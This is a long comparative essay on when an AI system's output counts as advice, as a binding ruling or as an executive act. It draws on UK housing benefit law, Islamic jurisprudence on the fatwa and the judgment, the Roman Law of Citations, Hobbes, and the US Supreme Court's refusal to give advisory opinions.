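# Separating AI advice from decisions that bind people

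## Opinions, rulings and executive acts

An AI system's output can affect a person in three ways. It can inform somebody else's decision about them, determine what they are entitled to, or change their situation directly. Lawyers attach different duties and remedies to each, and the jurist al-Qarafi made similar distinctions in thirteenth-century Cairo. The distinction needs renewed attention because one piece of software can now draft the advice, generate the decision letter and cancel the payment in a single run.

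Local councils in Britain pay housing benefit to help people on low incomes with their rent. Suppose a claimant moves house, and her council has to work out whether she still qualifies. A language model reads her file and writes a memo recommending that the council refuse the benefit. An officer sends her a letter refusing it. The payment system then cancels her next payment.

The memo is an *advisory output*, or opinion, which states what is true, lawful or best but leaves its recipient free to decide otherwise. The letter is a *binding ruling*, which determines a particular person's rights or duties and stands until an authorised body changes it. Cancelling the payment is an *executive act*, which changes someone's situation directly.

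In British law, *Housing benefit and council tax benefit*, a schedule to the Child Support, Pensions and Social Security Act 2000, has separate rules for each step. A council may get help from people with relevant knowledge on a question of fact that needs special expertise, but the council still makes the decision. (A model is not a person with relevant knowledge, though its memo would have the same role in the process.) Once the council has decided a claim, that claim is closed, and someone the council has turned down must claim again if her circumstances later change. If the council is already paying benefit, as in the example, it can replace its earlier decision with a new one after a change such as a house move. A separate power allows for regulations on suspending payments.

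Four questions tell the three kinds apart.

| | Advisory output (opinion) | Binding ruling | Executive act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | The model's memo | The refusal letter | The cancelled payment |
| Does it bind? | No | Yes, until an authorised body changes it | It settles no rights, but it takes effect at once |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; the officer may reject it | The claimant and the council | Nobody in law, though the claimant loses the money either way |
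| Can it be revised? | Freely | Only by set routes, such as revision by the council or an appeal | The council can restore the payment, but perhaps not the tenancy lost in the meantime |
| Who answers for it? | Whoever supplied it, for its quality; the council, for relying on it | The council | The council |

The example follows the natural order of advice, ruling and act, but real cases often do not. Under the regulations headed *Suspension and Termination of Benefit and Other Matters*, a council may suspend housing benefit as soon as it appears that "an issue arises" about whether the claimant meets the conditions, and resolve that issue later.

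The Upper Tribunal's *EF v The London Borough of Bromley* (2025) concerned a woman with a serious mental health condition who left one home in early November 2022 and moved into another in the same south-east London borough a month later, without telling the council about either move. On 11 January 2023 the council learned of her new address from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's national benefits, and suspended her payments the same day. It asked her for information, sent a reminder and got no reply. On 21 February it wrote that it had "de-suspended and stopped" her benefit. Her payments had stopped about six weeks before anyone ruled on whether she was entitled to them. AI plays no part in the judgment, but a system that suspends payments whenever two databases disagree would produce the same sequence.

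A public body can also fail to carry out a ruling. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *East Devon District Council (25 018 164)* (2026) records Ms X's complaint that the council would not pay her housing benefit, although a tribunal had ruled that she was entitled to it, and was threatening to evict her over the arrears. The ombudsman, who handles complaints about English councils, could not investigate because she had already gone to court, so these remain allegations.

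One claimant can have problems with all three kinds at once. In *Huntingdonshire District Council (25 000 200)* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman found that the council had made errors in assessing a woman's benefit, given her incorrect advice and sent her inaccurate letters about a suspension. These faults correspond fairly closely to a ruling, an opinion and an executive act. They also needed different remedies. The council could correct the award itself, but it made a separate discretionary payment to address the earlier shortfall.

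### Why the same words can be any of the three

"This claimant is not entitled to housing benefit" is an opinion when it appears in the model's memo, as it would be if a charity's adviser or a professor of welfare law had written it. In a decision letter from the council, it is a ruling. Entered as a status code in the payment system, it stops the payments. The wording and accuracy are the same in each case, but the issuer and the power they held are different.

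Suppose a surveyor assisting the council puts a reasonable rent for the flat at £180 a week. The council can disagree, and if it adopts the figure, the claimant can appeal against the resulting decision. If the same figure comes from a rent officer, an official with a statutory role in setting rents for benefit purposes, the position is different. Under *Housing benefit and council tax benefit*, the claimant cannot appeal against the part of the council's decision that adopts the rent officer's decision. This is true even if the surveyor valued the flat more carefully.

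People need to know who is deciding. A September 2026 entry in the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Housing benefit and council tax benefit* listing concerns a woman in Stockport who applied for a discretionary housing payment, a top-up for people who cannot cover their rent. Her landlord decided her application, and the council had not been open about that. The ombudsman found fault by the council but no significant injustice to her, and the council changed its website.

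A language model holds no office, so its text gains legal force only when a body with the power to rule adopts the text or sets up systems to issue it in that body's name. Engineers need similar distinctions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the housing case, a council could configure its software to send the memo to an officer on Monday and straight to the claimant as a refusal on Tuesday, without changing the model or its error rate.

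### Legal effect, finality, appeal and review

*Legal effect* means a change in someone's rights, duties or legal status. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). They include refusing someone housing support or a visa, determining the tax they owe and issuing a fine. Of the memo and the refusal letter, only the letter has legal effect on its own. Executive acts are harder to classify, so data protection law also covers effects that are "similarly significant". The ICO's example is an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud, which it treats as potentially significant because of the effect on the person's finances.

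A decision is *final* when it is settled enough to bind people, or for a court to hear a challenge to it. Under the 2000 Act, a housing benefit decision "shall be final", but with broad exceptions. The council may revise the decision, normally with effect from the original date. It may also supersede it with a new decision, which normally takes effect from the day the council makes it or the day the claimant asked for it. The claimant may also appeal. Unless somebody uses one of these routes, everybody has to act on the decision. An unadopted memo is not final, so a claimant who found a damning one in her file would usually have nothing to appeal against until the council acted on it.

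In a *merits appeal*, the appeal body decides afresh whether a decision was right and can replace it. With help from the mental health charity Mind, the Bromley claimant brought one to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears benefit appeals. She argued that her benefit should have stopped only for the gap between her two tenancies. The tribunal upheld the council's decision, reasoning that her entitlement had ended and that she now had to claim Universal Credit, the newer benefit replacing housing benefit.

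On a further appeal, Judge Nicholas Paines of the Upper Tribunal held that this was an error of law. The First-tier Tribunal could not treat the council's decision as settling the matter, because that decision was what was under appeal. It had to determine what decision the law required on 21 February 2023, and it could use evidence about that date that the council had not seen. The judge remade the decision so that her entitlement lapsed only from 14 November to 5 December 2022, unless either side raised further arguments within 28 days.

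If the council had erred because of a model's memo, an appeal of this kind could have corrected the result without anyone having to establish how the model went wrong, because the tribunal would have examined the tenancy itself. That is a considerable advantage, but only for claimants who manage to appeal. Even with an advocate, this claimant waited two years and nine months after the suspension for a ruling in her favour.

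In *judicial review*, a court checks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes how English courts treat a common complaint, that officials did not find out enough before deciding. The choice of what inquiries to make is mainly the authority's. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, so it is not enough for a claimant to show that more inquiries would have been sensible. If the claimant wins, the court usually sends the decision back to the same authority, which may lawfully refuse again. The memo does matter in judicial review, because the council may have to show that it had a rational basis for relying on it.

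### Where AI outputs feed decisions now

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, and it says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, an MP had asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In its reply, published in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave none of these figures and said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, because a model can choose which claims to review and staff can then decide whether to refer them.

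American states are doing something similar with food aid. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a late 2026 Newsweek report by Blake, describes systems in Michigan and Nevada and one that West Virginia expects to have fully running by early 2027. Michigan's tool checks cases before approval. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. Nevada's tool gives possible errors a risk score to show caseworkers where to look first. Officials in all three states say that caseworkers make the decisions. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case wrongly, so it is hard to judge how much caseworkers should defer to it. The states also have a reason to act on the flags, because a new federal law will eventually require most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to cover part of the cost of benefits.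 The main error rate does not count eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away.

All these agencies describe their systems as advisory. The ICO, a regulator, examined similar descriptions in hiring when it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, quotes its key finding that many employers that automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement means review by a person who has the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The law firm Reed Smith reports from the same study that many organisations claimed to have human review, but that it was often inconsistent or superficial. Thirty employers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole economy, but they are enough to show that an organisation can sincerely call its software advisory and be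 wrong.

The same issue arises in other fields, though less detail is public. PYMNTS's *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026) reports that the Home Office faces a possible investigation into its use of AI in asylum cases, following research by the campaigners Open Rights Group. The ICO describes the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision, and tells organisations to consider effects on insurance and access to medical treatment. These examples illustrate what the law covers but don't show how often such decisions happen. In the courts, AI typically produces a risk assessment that a judge reads before ruling. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites research in which such scores changed how people weighed the evidence, even though those people still made the formal decision. Ji also argues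 that a system exercises a kind of authority well before the final decision, for instance when it turns a family's need into a predicted cost.

Whether an AI's output counts as advice or a decision affects the legal protections people have. Since 5 February 2026, as Huq explains, people in the UK who are subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing of personal data have had safeguards that include the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Those safeguards do not apply where a human was meaningfully involved, even if the AI materially influenced the outcome, although the public authority remains legally responsible either way. The claimant therefore has only her ordinary right of appeal if the housing officer reads the memo, checks the tenancy and could have said no. But if the officer signs whatever the model produces, the memo is in substance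 the ruling, and she should have the additional safeguards.

One question is when advice has become a decision, whatever it is officially called. The answer depends on the law and on what officials actually do with the advice. A separate question is when advice should be allowed to become a decision. A court's answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, since a council might openly admit that its software makes the decisions and still be wrong to let it.

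## How Islamic law separates the fatwa, the judgment and the ruler's act

A Muslim can ask a *mufti*, a qualified scholar, what religious law requires. The answer is called a *fatwa*. A *qadi*, or judge, settles disputes, and the ruler, whom legal texts often call the *imam*, governs. In medieval Egypt and Syria, the same man could hold more than one of these roles. *Between Qadis and Muftis* (Fernandes 2002) cites an endowment deed that paid the chief judge of Damascus a salary for also serving as a mufti. When such a man spoke, people could reasonably wonder whether he was giving an opinion or a ruling.

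Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) sets out three kinds of official statement in his treatise *The Criterion for Distinguishing Legal Opinions from Judicial Rulings*. A mufti's fatwa is non-binding advice. A judge's ruling binds the parties and ends their dispute. A ruler's administrative act also binds, but he or a later ruler can revise it. Yusob and Ali report in *Judicial Judgement in Islamic Judiciary* (2024) that al-Qarafi wrote the treatise because he had noticed that people failed to distinguish rulings from fatwas, especially in their legal effects.

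The confusion mattered because Sunni law has four schools, which disagree on many points. According to Jackson's *From Prophetic Actions to Constitutional Theory* (1993), the Shafi'i school was the most powerful in Egypt at the time, and al-Qarafi's own Maliki school was fast losing ground to the Hanafis. A Maliki who mistook a Shafi'i judge's ruling for an opinion might feel free to ignore it. If he mistook a Shafi'i fatwa for a ruling, he would think he had to obey another school.

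Al-Qarafi defined a ruling as the creation of an obligation or a release in a dispute over worldly interests, on a question where jurists hold competing views of similar strength. A judge therefore differs from a mufti, who only reports what he finds the law to be. A judge creates a release when, for example, he rules that an owner's title to farmland has lapsed because the land has gone back to waste. He orders nobody to do anything, but anyone may now take the land. A judge cannot rule on whether somebody's prayer was valid, because that is not a dispute over worldly interests.

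Some of what a judge says from the bench is still only opinion. Jackson translates al-Qarafi's example of a Maliki judge who orders a man to pay his divorced wife a parting gift. The Maliki school recommends the gift without requiring it, so the order is a fatwa and the husband may decline. A judge can also act as an administrator, as when he sells an orphan's property, and another judge may review such a sale.

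In the housing benefit example, the memo corresponds to al-Qarafi's opinion and the refusal letter to his ruling. The cancelled payment belongs to his third category, the ruler's act, which includes standing orders and public policy as well as single steps like this one.

### The same complaint before a mufti and a judge

Suppose a woman says that her husband gives her too little to live on. She can ask a mufti about it or sue her husband before a judge.

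The mufti may answer even if the woman's question is hypothetical and she has no husband, but the judge needs a real dispute, and anything he says about an imaginary one has no legal consequences. The mufti can take her account as she gives it. As Yusob and Ali explain, he may ask about the facts to understand the question, but he has no duty to verify them, and it is not his place to weigh evidence or argument. The judge must establish what the husband actually pays, and hear the husband's defence and the witnesses before he rules.

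Al-Qarafi wrote that a mufti relies on scriptural evidence, such as the Quran and the Prophet's practice, while a judge relies on courtroom evidence, such as testimony and confession. The mufti's answer therefore applies only if the facts are as the questioner described them, though the mufti doesn't state this condition.

Anyone who treats a fatwa as a judgment therefore mistakes its legal force and also overlooks that nobody has heard the husband's side. An officer who signs the housing memo without checking the tenancy makes a similar mistake, because the model may have stated the rules correctly but applied them to an outdated file.

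In other respects the mufti has more freedom. He can tell the woman that an act is recommended, permitted or disliked, whereas a judge's ruling must impose an obligation. He can answer questions about worship, which judges may not decide, and about belief, which they may decide only in restricted cases such as apostasy. Yusob and Ali also cite the modern scholar Na'im Yasin, who thinks the judge has the harder job, partly because litigants are trying to win and are trickier than people seeking advice.

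A judge's ruling in a marriage case affects only the two spouses, but a mufti's answer can guide every wife who hears of it. Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya, a fourteenth-century Hanbali jurist, concluded that both offices were dangerous to hold. The judge faces more danger in the particular case because the parties must obey him, while the mufti faces more in that his opinion reaches beyond the questioner to everyone else who follows it.

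Ibn Qayyim's point is a good reason not to assume advice is harmless just because it has no legal force. A wrong refusal letter harms one claimant, who at least knows the council has refused her and can appeal. If a popular chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify for a benefit, many may never apply, so they will have no decision to challenge.

### What the Prophet said, and in what capacity

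Al-Qarafi's hardest cases concerned Muhammad, who was God's messenger, a mufti, a judge and a head of state. His recorded words are a source of law, but their effect depends on which role he was acting in. *The Position of the Prophet, may prayers and peace be upon him*, by Jundal (جوندل), quotes the rules that al-Qarafi set out in another book, the *Furuq* ("Distinctions"). If the Prophet was conveying revelation or giving a fatwa, his words are general law and anyone may act on them without asking permission. If he was acting as ruler, nobody may do the same without the present ruler's permission. If he was acting as judge, a person needs a judge's ruling before doing the same.

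One of the disputed statements is "If anyone revives dead land, it belongs to him." It appears in *كتاب الأقضية* (the "Book of Judgements"), part of the hadith collection of Malik, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school. Dead land is land that nobody owns or uses, and a person revives it by putting it to use, for example by farming it. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, thought the Prophet was speaking as ruler, so a settler needs the current ruler's permission to own the land. Malik and al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, took the statement as a fatwa, so in their view the settler needs nobody's permission.

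Malik did require permission for land close to a settlement. Al-Qarafi saw no contradiction, explaining that claims near a town lead to quarrels, which the authorities have to prevent, so the requirement does not depend on the capacity in which the Prophet spoke. Abu Hanifa's two leading students disagreed with their teacher and did not require permission.

The other well-known case resembles the wife's complaint above. Hind bint Utba told the Prophet that her husband, Abu Sufyan, was a miser who did not give her and her child enough. The Prophet told her to take enough for the two of them, within reason. If this was a fatwa, it set a general rule that people who cannot get what someone owes them may take it from that person's property without going to court. Al-Shafi'i held this view. If it was a judgment, it settled only Hind's claim, and anyone else in her position must first get a ruling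 from a judge. This was the better-known position in Malik's school.

Al-Qarafi gave the argument for each side. Hind was claiming money from a named man, which is a matter for judges, whereas fatwas are usually general. But reports placed Abu Sufyan in the town at the time, and a judge may not rule against someone who is present without telling him or hearing him. Al-Qarafi took the lack of a hearing as evidence that no judgment had taken place, so he thought the fatwa reading was more natural, though it went against the usual view of his own school.

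Jundal discusses an example that shows the third role most clearly. One year the Prophet forbade people to keep meat from the festival sacrifice for more than three days. The next year they asked whether the ban still applied, and he told them to eat, share and store the meat. He explained that he had imposed the ban to help needy people who had come to the town the year before. The twentieth-century scholar Ahmad Shakir read the ban as the act of a ruler. People had to obey it while it was in force, and a later ruler may issue a similar order in a similar shortage, but it never became a permanent rule about meat.

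Jurists could not settle any of these cases from the words alone. They had to look at the circumstances, such as who was present and what problem the Prophet was dealing with. Where the circumstances were unclear, they needed a presumption. Jackson notes that Malik and al-Shafi'i took most of the Prophet's acts to be fatwas.

Jackson suspects that al-Qarafi's purpose was mainly political. If most of what even the Prophet did was fatwa, then most of what a caliph does may also be mere opinion, which binds nobody. As evidence, Jackson notes that al-Qarafi left the theory out of his later textbook on legal method, where a purely legal doctrine would have belonged. This evidence is suggestive, and Jackson is tentative about it. For al-Qarafi, calling a statement an opinion took power away from the ruler, whereas a public body today can benefit from calling its software advisory.

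### Why a judge's ruling was hard to undo

Jackson translates another of al-Qarafi's examples. A man declares that if he ever marries a certain woman, the marriage will end in divorce the moment it begins. Later he marries her. Jurists disagreed about whether such words take effect. One judge rules that the marriage is valid, but the couple later come before a second judge, who believes the words do cause a divorce. Al-Qarafi says the second judge must still uphold the marriage and may not issue a fatwa requiring the couple to separate.

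Before the first ruling, a mufti could teach either view. Afterwards only one view applied to this couple, but the general question stayed open, so the second judge could follow his own view when the next couple came to him.

For an error of law, al-Qarafi let a later judge set a ruling aside only if it contradicted one of four things:

- the consensus of jurists;
- an established legal principle;
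- an unambiguous text;
- a clear analogy from settled law.

A ruling of that kind falls outside his definition, because the view behind it is too weak to count as one side of a real disagreement. The second judge could not overturn a ruling just because he found the other side's argument better. This is closer to modern judicial review than to a merits appeal, since the second judge asks whether the first stayed within the range of defensible law.

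Al-Qarafi defended this finality on practical grounds. If every judge could reopen any judgment he disagreed with, disputes would continue after judgment, which would defeat the purpose of appointing judges. This could happen in a city with several schools of law, where the losing side could look for a judge from a school that favoured it.

Al-Qarafi thought a final ruling could still be mistaken. Jundal quotes him citing the Prophet, who warned people bringing him disputes that some of them might argue better than others. If the Prophet awarded a man something that belonged to another, the man should not take it, for it was "a piece of fire". Al-Qarafi concluded that a judgment follows the arguments and evidence put before the judge, so even the Prophet's judgment could give property to the wrong person. The judgment would end the lawsuit, but the winner would still be doing wrong by keeping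 what he knew was not his.

The finality al-Qarafi gives a judge's ruling is easier to defend when the judge has heard both sides. An agency that issued benefits rulings straight from a database could also argue that outcomes need to be settled, but it would not have held the hearing that makes it reasonable to treat a ruling as final.

### How an opinion becomes binding

A fatwa can inform a judge's ruling, but it is not itself a ruling. Fernandes quotes the fifteenth-century jurist al-Tarabulusi, who says that a judge who finds no answer in his sources and does not trust himself to work one out should ask a mufti and base his judgment on the reply, but should never rule without full knowledge of the legal issue. The judge may therefore use the mufti's reasoning as long as he understands it, but he must still hear the parties and make the ruling himself.

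Rulers wanted fatwas for a different reason. They already had the power to act, and they hoped that a scholar's approval would quiet their critics. Around 1400, as the conqueror Timur advanced on Syria, the government in Cairo asked a gathering of scholars whether it could lawfully seize a third or a half of the merchants' capital to equip the army. The judge Jamal al-Din al-Malati replied that the rulers had the power to do it on their own decision. If they wanted to base it on a fatwa, however, none of the scholars could give them one. He was refusing to let an act of power pass as a finding of law. (Al-Malati was no saint, and Fernandes notes that people often accused him of issuing fatwas that allowed the eating of hashish.)

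Refusing was risky. Some twenty years earlier, the scholar al-Bulqini had complained to a meeting of military commanders that they asked judges for opinions and dismissed those whose opinions they disliked. An opinion given under threat of dismissal is not binding and has little value as advice.

Some modern states have turned fatwas into law by a formal step, much as Roman emperors gave certain jurists' opinions official standing. Yusob and Ali explain that in Malaysia's federal territories, which include Kuala Lumpur, a 1993 Act on the administration of Islamic law recognises a mufti's statement as a fatwa only after the government gazette has published it. The fatwa is then binding. Under a separate 1997 Act, a person who defies it faces a fine of up to 3,000 ringgit, up to two years in prison, or both. Yusob and Ali add that without these provisions a fatwa would not be binding, just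 as it is not in Islamic law generally.

Gazetting a fatwa makes it binding without adding the safeguards of a trial, since the mufti still doesn't hear parties or test evidence. In Ibn Qayyim's terms, a gazetted fatwa applies to a whole population, as an opinion does, but it binds people as a judgment does. It works like legislation, and a court still has to convict somebody before the penalty applies.

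*Latent Role of the Islamic Responsa (Fatwá) in the Saudi Legal System* (Yakar and Dindaroğlu, 2025) describes how Saudi Arabia used royal decrees to give fatwas legal force before it began to codify its law. The state fatwa institution, the Dar al-Ifta, dates from 1953. The government sometimes adopted an existing fatwa and sometimes asked for a new one to support a rule it wanted to make. In 1982 a decree adopted a fatwa on brigandage, at a time when judges were reluctant to impose the severe punishments the law prescribed. The fatwa left it to the court to classify the offence and set the penalty. Cases involving execution or corporal punishment then went to the king, who either confirmed the sentence or sent it back.

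A 2004 decree went further by requiring fertility clinics to follow the fatwas of the Council of Senior Scholars, the highest body in the Dar al-Ifta, including fatwas the council had not yet issued. When the council permitted egg freezing in 2019 for cancer patients whose treatment could damage their fertility, the limits of that opinion became binding on every clinic without a new decree.

A public body that promises in advance to follow a model's recommendations makes a similar commitment. The Saudi government at least knew whose opinions it was adopting, and two other committees had prepared reports before the council decided on egg freezing. A supplier can update a model without comparable deliberation, and the body that relies on it may not notice that the advice has changed.

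Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving shows how closely a fatwa can depend on the policy it supports. The ban began as a fatwa and became binding through an Interior Ministry decree. The government later repealed the ban under its Vision 2030 reforms, and the Dar al-Ifta issued another fatwa permitting women to drive. Historians disagree about whether the religious scholars or the government led. Yakar and Dindaroğlu cite Muhammad al-Atawneh, who argues that the scholars gained influence by joining the state, and Aharon Layish, who thinks the government increasingly used them to legitimise what it had already decided. The driving case fits Layish's account better.

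### Whether a machine can be a mufti

Although a fatwa does not bind, al-Sharif (2026) argues in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* that a mufti may not delegate the issuing of fatwas to a machine. Al-Sharif holds that an AI system is not a mufti, that nobody can attribute a fatwa to it, and that a mufti bears the whole religious responsibility for anything he issues with its help. Jordan's official fatwa department published the article on its website on 26 April 2026, but the article is one researcher's signed view and not a formal resolution of the department.

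Al-Sharif still thinks a mufti may use AI to collect the views of different schools, index evidence, search old fatwas and help define exactly what jurists disagree about. For this list he draws on two 2025 papers, Hanan Jastaniah's on generative AI and Maryam al-Kandari's on ChatGPT. He also lists guidelines, citing a charter on digital fatwas from the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide, an international association. Under these guidelines, the mufti must review every output critically and tell the questioner that the fatwa is the product of human reasoning. On major new problems, he should use AI only to understand the facts.

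Al-Sharif makes two arguments against a machine mufti. The first is that AI works within the data it is given and cannot tell a stronger legal opinion from a weaker one. He offers no test of this claim, and better systems could disprove it. The second is that a machine meets none of the traditional conditions for a mufti, which include being a Muslim with legal and moral responsibility, being pious, and being able to bear the consequences of the answer. The second argument is stronger because it would hold even if a model analysed every text flawlessly.

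It is weaker as a guarantee of good advice. Human muftis have often fallen short of the same conditions. Fernandes describes how scholars in the late fourteenth century sold unqualified people licences to issue fatwas. But peers could challenge bad muftis and have them barred. Around 1359 a council heard accusations that the fatwas of a scholar called Ibn al-Naqqash departed from the teaching of his school. He lost the right to issue fatwas, and he could preach in public only if he read from a book.

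His punishment suggests a smaller role that a machine might fill, reading out what qualified people have already written. Al-Qarafi considered a human version of this. Islamic Law Blog's *Al-Qarāfī's collection of legal distinctions* (2018) notes that in the *Furuq* he distinguished three levels of jurist and the opinions that each may give. A jurist at the lowest level has studied only a short handbook of his school. He may pass on a rule from it if he is certain that the rule has no exceptions stated elsewhere and that it covers the exact case he has been asked about, not just a similar one. A jurist at the next level knows the exceptions and may give opinions from everything he has learned, but he may not extend it to new cases. Only a jurist who has also mastered the principles behind the rules may do that.

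A search tool that returns a published fatwa word for word resembles the student with the handbook. It would still have to match the fatwa to the questioner's case, and al-Sharif warns that automated answers can take texts out of context and overlook the circumstances of the person asking. A chatbot that composes its own answer to an unfamiliar question is attempting the work of the highest level, and usually nobody has examined whether it can do this.

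People will still consult a machine that is denied the title of mufti. A fatwa has always depended on the trust of the person who asked for it, and someone who trusts a chatbot can follow its answer without any institution's approval. Al-Sharif accepts this when he gives muftis the added duty of teaching the public how a fatwa differs from a technical response. The state has more control over which opinions become law. Under the Malaysian rules, only a mufti's statement can become a binding fatwa, so a mufti would have to issue a model's draft as his own before publication in the gazette could give it any force.

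## How advice has become binding in Roman, international and administrative law

Malaysia's gazetted fatwas are binding because a statute gives them force. Secular legal systems have also made advice binding, sometimes without a statute. In some cases, the people who received the advice were legally free to ignore it, but the consequences of doing so would have been too serious.

### Hobbes on counsel and command

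The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes noticed that a commander and an adviser may both say "do this", so the words alone don't distinguish them. In *Leviathan* (1651), he separated command from counsel by the reason for acting. A commander expects others to obey simply because he wills it, from which Hobbes inferred that he has his own benefit in view, while an adviser argues from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes considered it a command when Jesus told his disciples to fetch an ass from the village, because Jesus wanted the ass. He considered "Repent, and be baptized" counsel, because only the listeners would suffer if they ignored it.

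For the same reason, Hobbes thought that nobody could be obliged to follow counsel. Anyone who ignores it bears the harm himself, so whether to follow it is his own affair. This reasoning applies to a patient advised by a doctor, but not to the housing officer who receives the memo. If the officer wrongly rejects or wrongly follows the advice, the claimant bears the harm.

Hobbes allowed one exception, that counsel takes on the nature of a command if a person covenants to follow it. Governments make such promises in statutes and treaties.

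Hobbes also argued that a ruler who asks for advice may not punish the adviser for it, even if most people disagree with it, provided that it addresses the question. His reason was that anyone who asks for counsel lets the adviser answer as he thinks best, and he called the person who asks the "author" of the advice. The commanders in Cairo who dismissed judges for unwelcome opinions broke this rule. But Hobbes held that a subject who advises another subject to break the law may be punished, even if the adviser did not know the law.

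Hobbes distrusted advice that was pressed too hard, which he called exhortation, because he thought an adviser who gives it is usually serving himself. A good adviser, in his view, has no interest that conflicts with the listener's and gives reasons in plain terms. He also thought it better to hear advisers one at a time, because the listener can interrupt and test each argument, whereas in an assembly some people vote out of fear or to please a good speaker. He compared a ruler who can act only when most of his advisers agree to a tennis player whom others push to the ball in a wheelbarrow. Twelve centuries earlier, two Roman emperors had placed a similar constraint on their judges.

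### How Roman judges came to count jurists

Many Roman judges were laymen who relied on jurists, experts whose answers to legal questions were called *responsa*. The first emperor, Augustus, seems to have allowed certain jurists to answer with his backing, although later editors altered the passages that describe this. The jurist Gaius described the rule of his own day in his *Institutes*, a textbook from the second century AD. The authorised jurists' opinion had the force of law if they agreed, but if they disagreed, the judge could follow whichever opinion he chose. Gaius attributed this freedom to a written reply from the emperor Hadrian.

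The experts could therefore bind the judge only when they all agreed, and a single dissent left him free to choose.

By the fifth century the great jurists were long dead, and judges faced a mass of their writings. On 7 November 426 the emperors Theodosius II and Valentinian III wrote to the Senate in Rome about which writings had authority. Their letter, known as the Law of Citations and translated into French in Bassano's *Introduction historique au droit*, confirmed the works of Papinian, Paul, Ulpian, Gaius and Modestinus, and gave Gaius the same standing as the others. A judge had to follow the majority of the jurists who had addressed the point. In a tie, Papinian's view prevailed, and if he had not written on the point, the judge could choose.

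Suppose a merchant agrees to buy some wine, and it turns sour in the seller's cellar before delivery. The table gives invented opinions from five jurists on whether the merchant must pay, and treats all five jurists as authorised under the older rule.

| Who wrote on the point | Merchant must pay | Merchant need not pay | Older rule in Gaius | Law of 426 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five jurists | Papinian, Paul | Ulpian, Gaius, Modestinus | Judge chooses | Need not pay, by three to two |
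| All except Modestinus | Papinian, Paul | Ulpian, Gaius | Judge chooses | Must pay, because Papinian breaks the tie |
| Paul and Ulpian only | Paul | Ulpian | Judge chooses | Judge chooses |

The merchant loses in the second row only because Modestinus never wrote about sour wine. No jurist has changed his mind between the two rows, and nobody has offered a new argument.

The legal historian Alan Watson thought the Law of Citations was a low point of Roman jurisprudence because it found the correct opinion "by counting heads, not by choosing the best solution". The reference article *Law of Citations* quotes this view alongside a more favorable one, that the law made judging simpler at a time of growing ignorance and corruption. Both views are fair, because counting heads limits the damage a bad judge can do but restricts a good judge just as much.

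The Law of Citations also counted jurists' opinions in an odd way. Modestinus had been Ulpian's pupil, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent opinions would have been. *From the Law of Citations to Justinian's Digest* asks why Julian, the greatest jurist of his age, ranked below Gaius and Modestinus, and why the law excluded Paul's and Ulpian's notes on Papinian's work. A judge could count Paul's other writings against Papinian, but not his note on the passage at issue.

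About a century later the emperor Justinian dropped the method. He told the commissioners compiling his *Digest*, a collection of jurists' writings, not to judge an opinion by the number of authors who held it, since a lesser jurist might be right where many greater ones were wrong. He also let them use the excluded notes.

### Courts that give advice

In Rome judges received the advice. When judges give it, they may later have to decide a case on the same question.

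This problem arose in the United States in 1793, when George Washington's government was trying to stay out of the war between revolutionary France and its enemies. America's treaties with France raised awkward legal questions, and in July the secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson, asked the justices of the Supreme Court whether they would advise the president. In his letter, which The Founders' Constitution reprints under *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1*, he gave two reasons. The justices' knowledge would guard against errors that threatened the peace, and their authority would "insure the respect of all parties". The first is an ordinary reason to seek advice, but the second resembles why Cairo's rulers wanted fatwas, since Jefferson hoped that other people would treat the advice as more than advice.

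One precedent for the request dates from November 1607, when James I of England called his judges to the Privy Council on two successive Sundays, as Keith recounts in *The Advisory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. They debated whether the king himself could decide which court had jurisdiction over a dispute.

The American justices declined to advise the president on the neutrality policy. In their letter of 8 August 1793, John Jay, James Wilson and three colleagues pointed out that the Constitution lets the president require opinions from the heads of executive departments, and they thought its drafters had deliberately limited that power to those departments. They also mentioned the separation of powers and their position as judges of last resort. A shipowner who lost a cargo under the policy might later sue, and the case could reach them. If they had already told the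 president the answer, they would have decided the point without hearing the shipowner.

The justices' refusal to advise President Washington set the precedent that the Supreme Court does not give advisory opinions, according to the National Archives in *Letter from the Justices of the Supreme Court to President George Washington*. The Constitution did not clearly require this. It gives federal courts power over "cases" and does not mention advice, according to an Oxford University Press commentary on the episode. Australia's High Court also refused to give advisory opinions, while Canada's Supreme Court regularly answers questions from the federal government.

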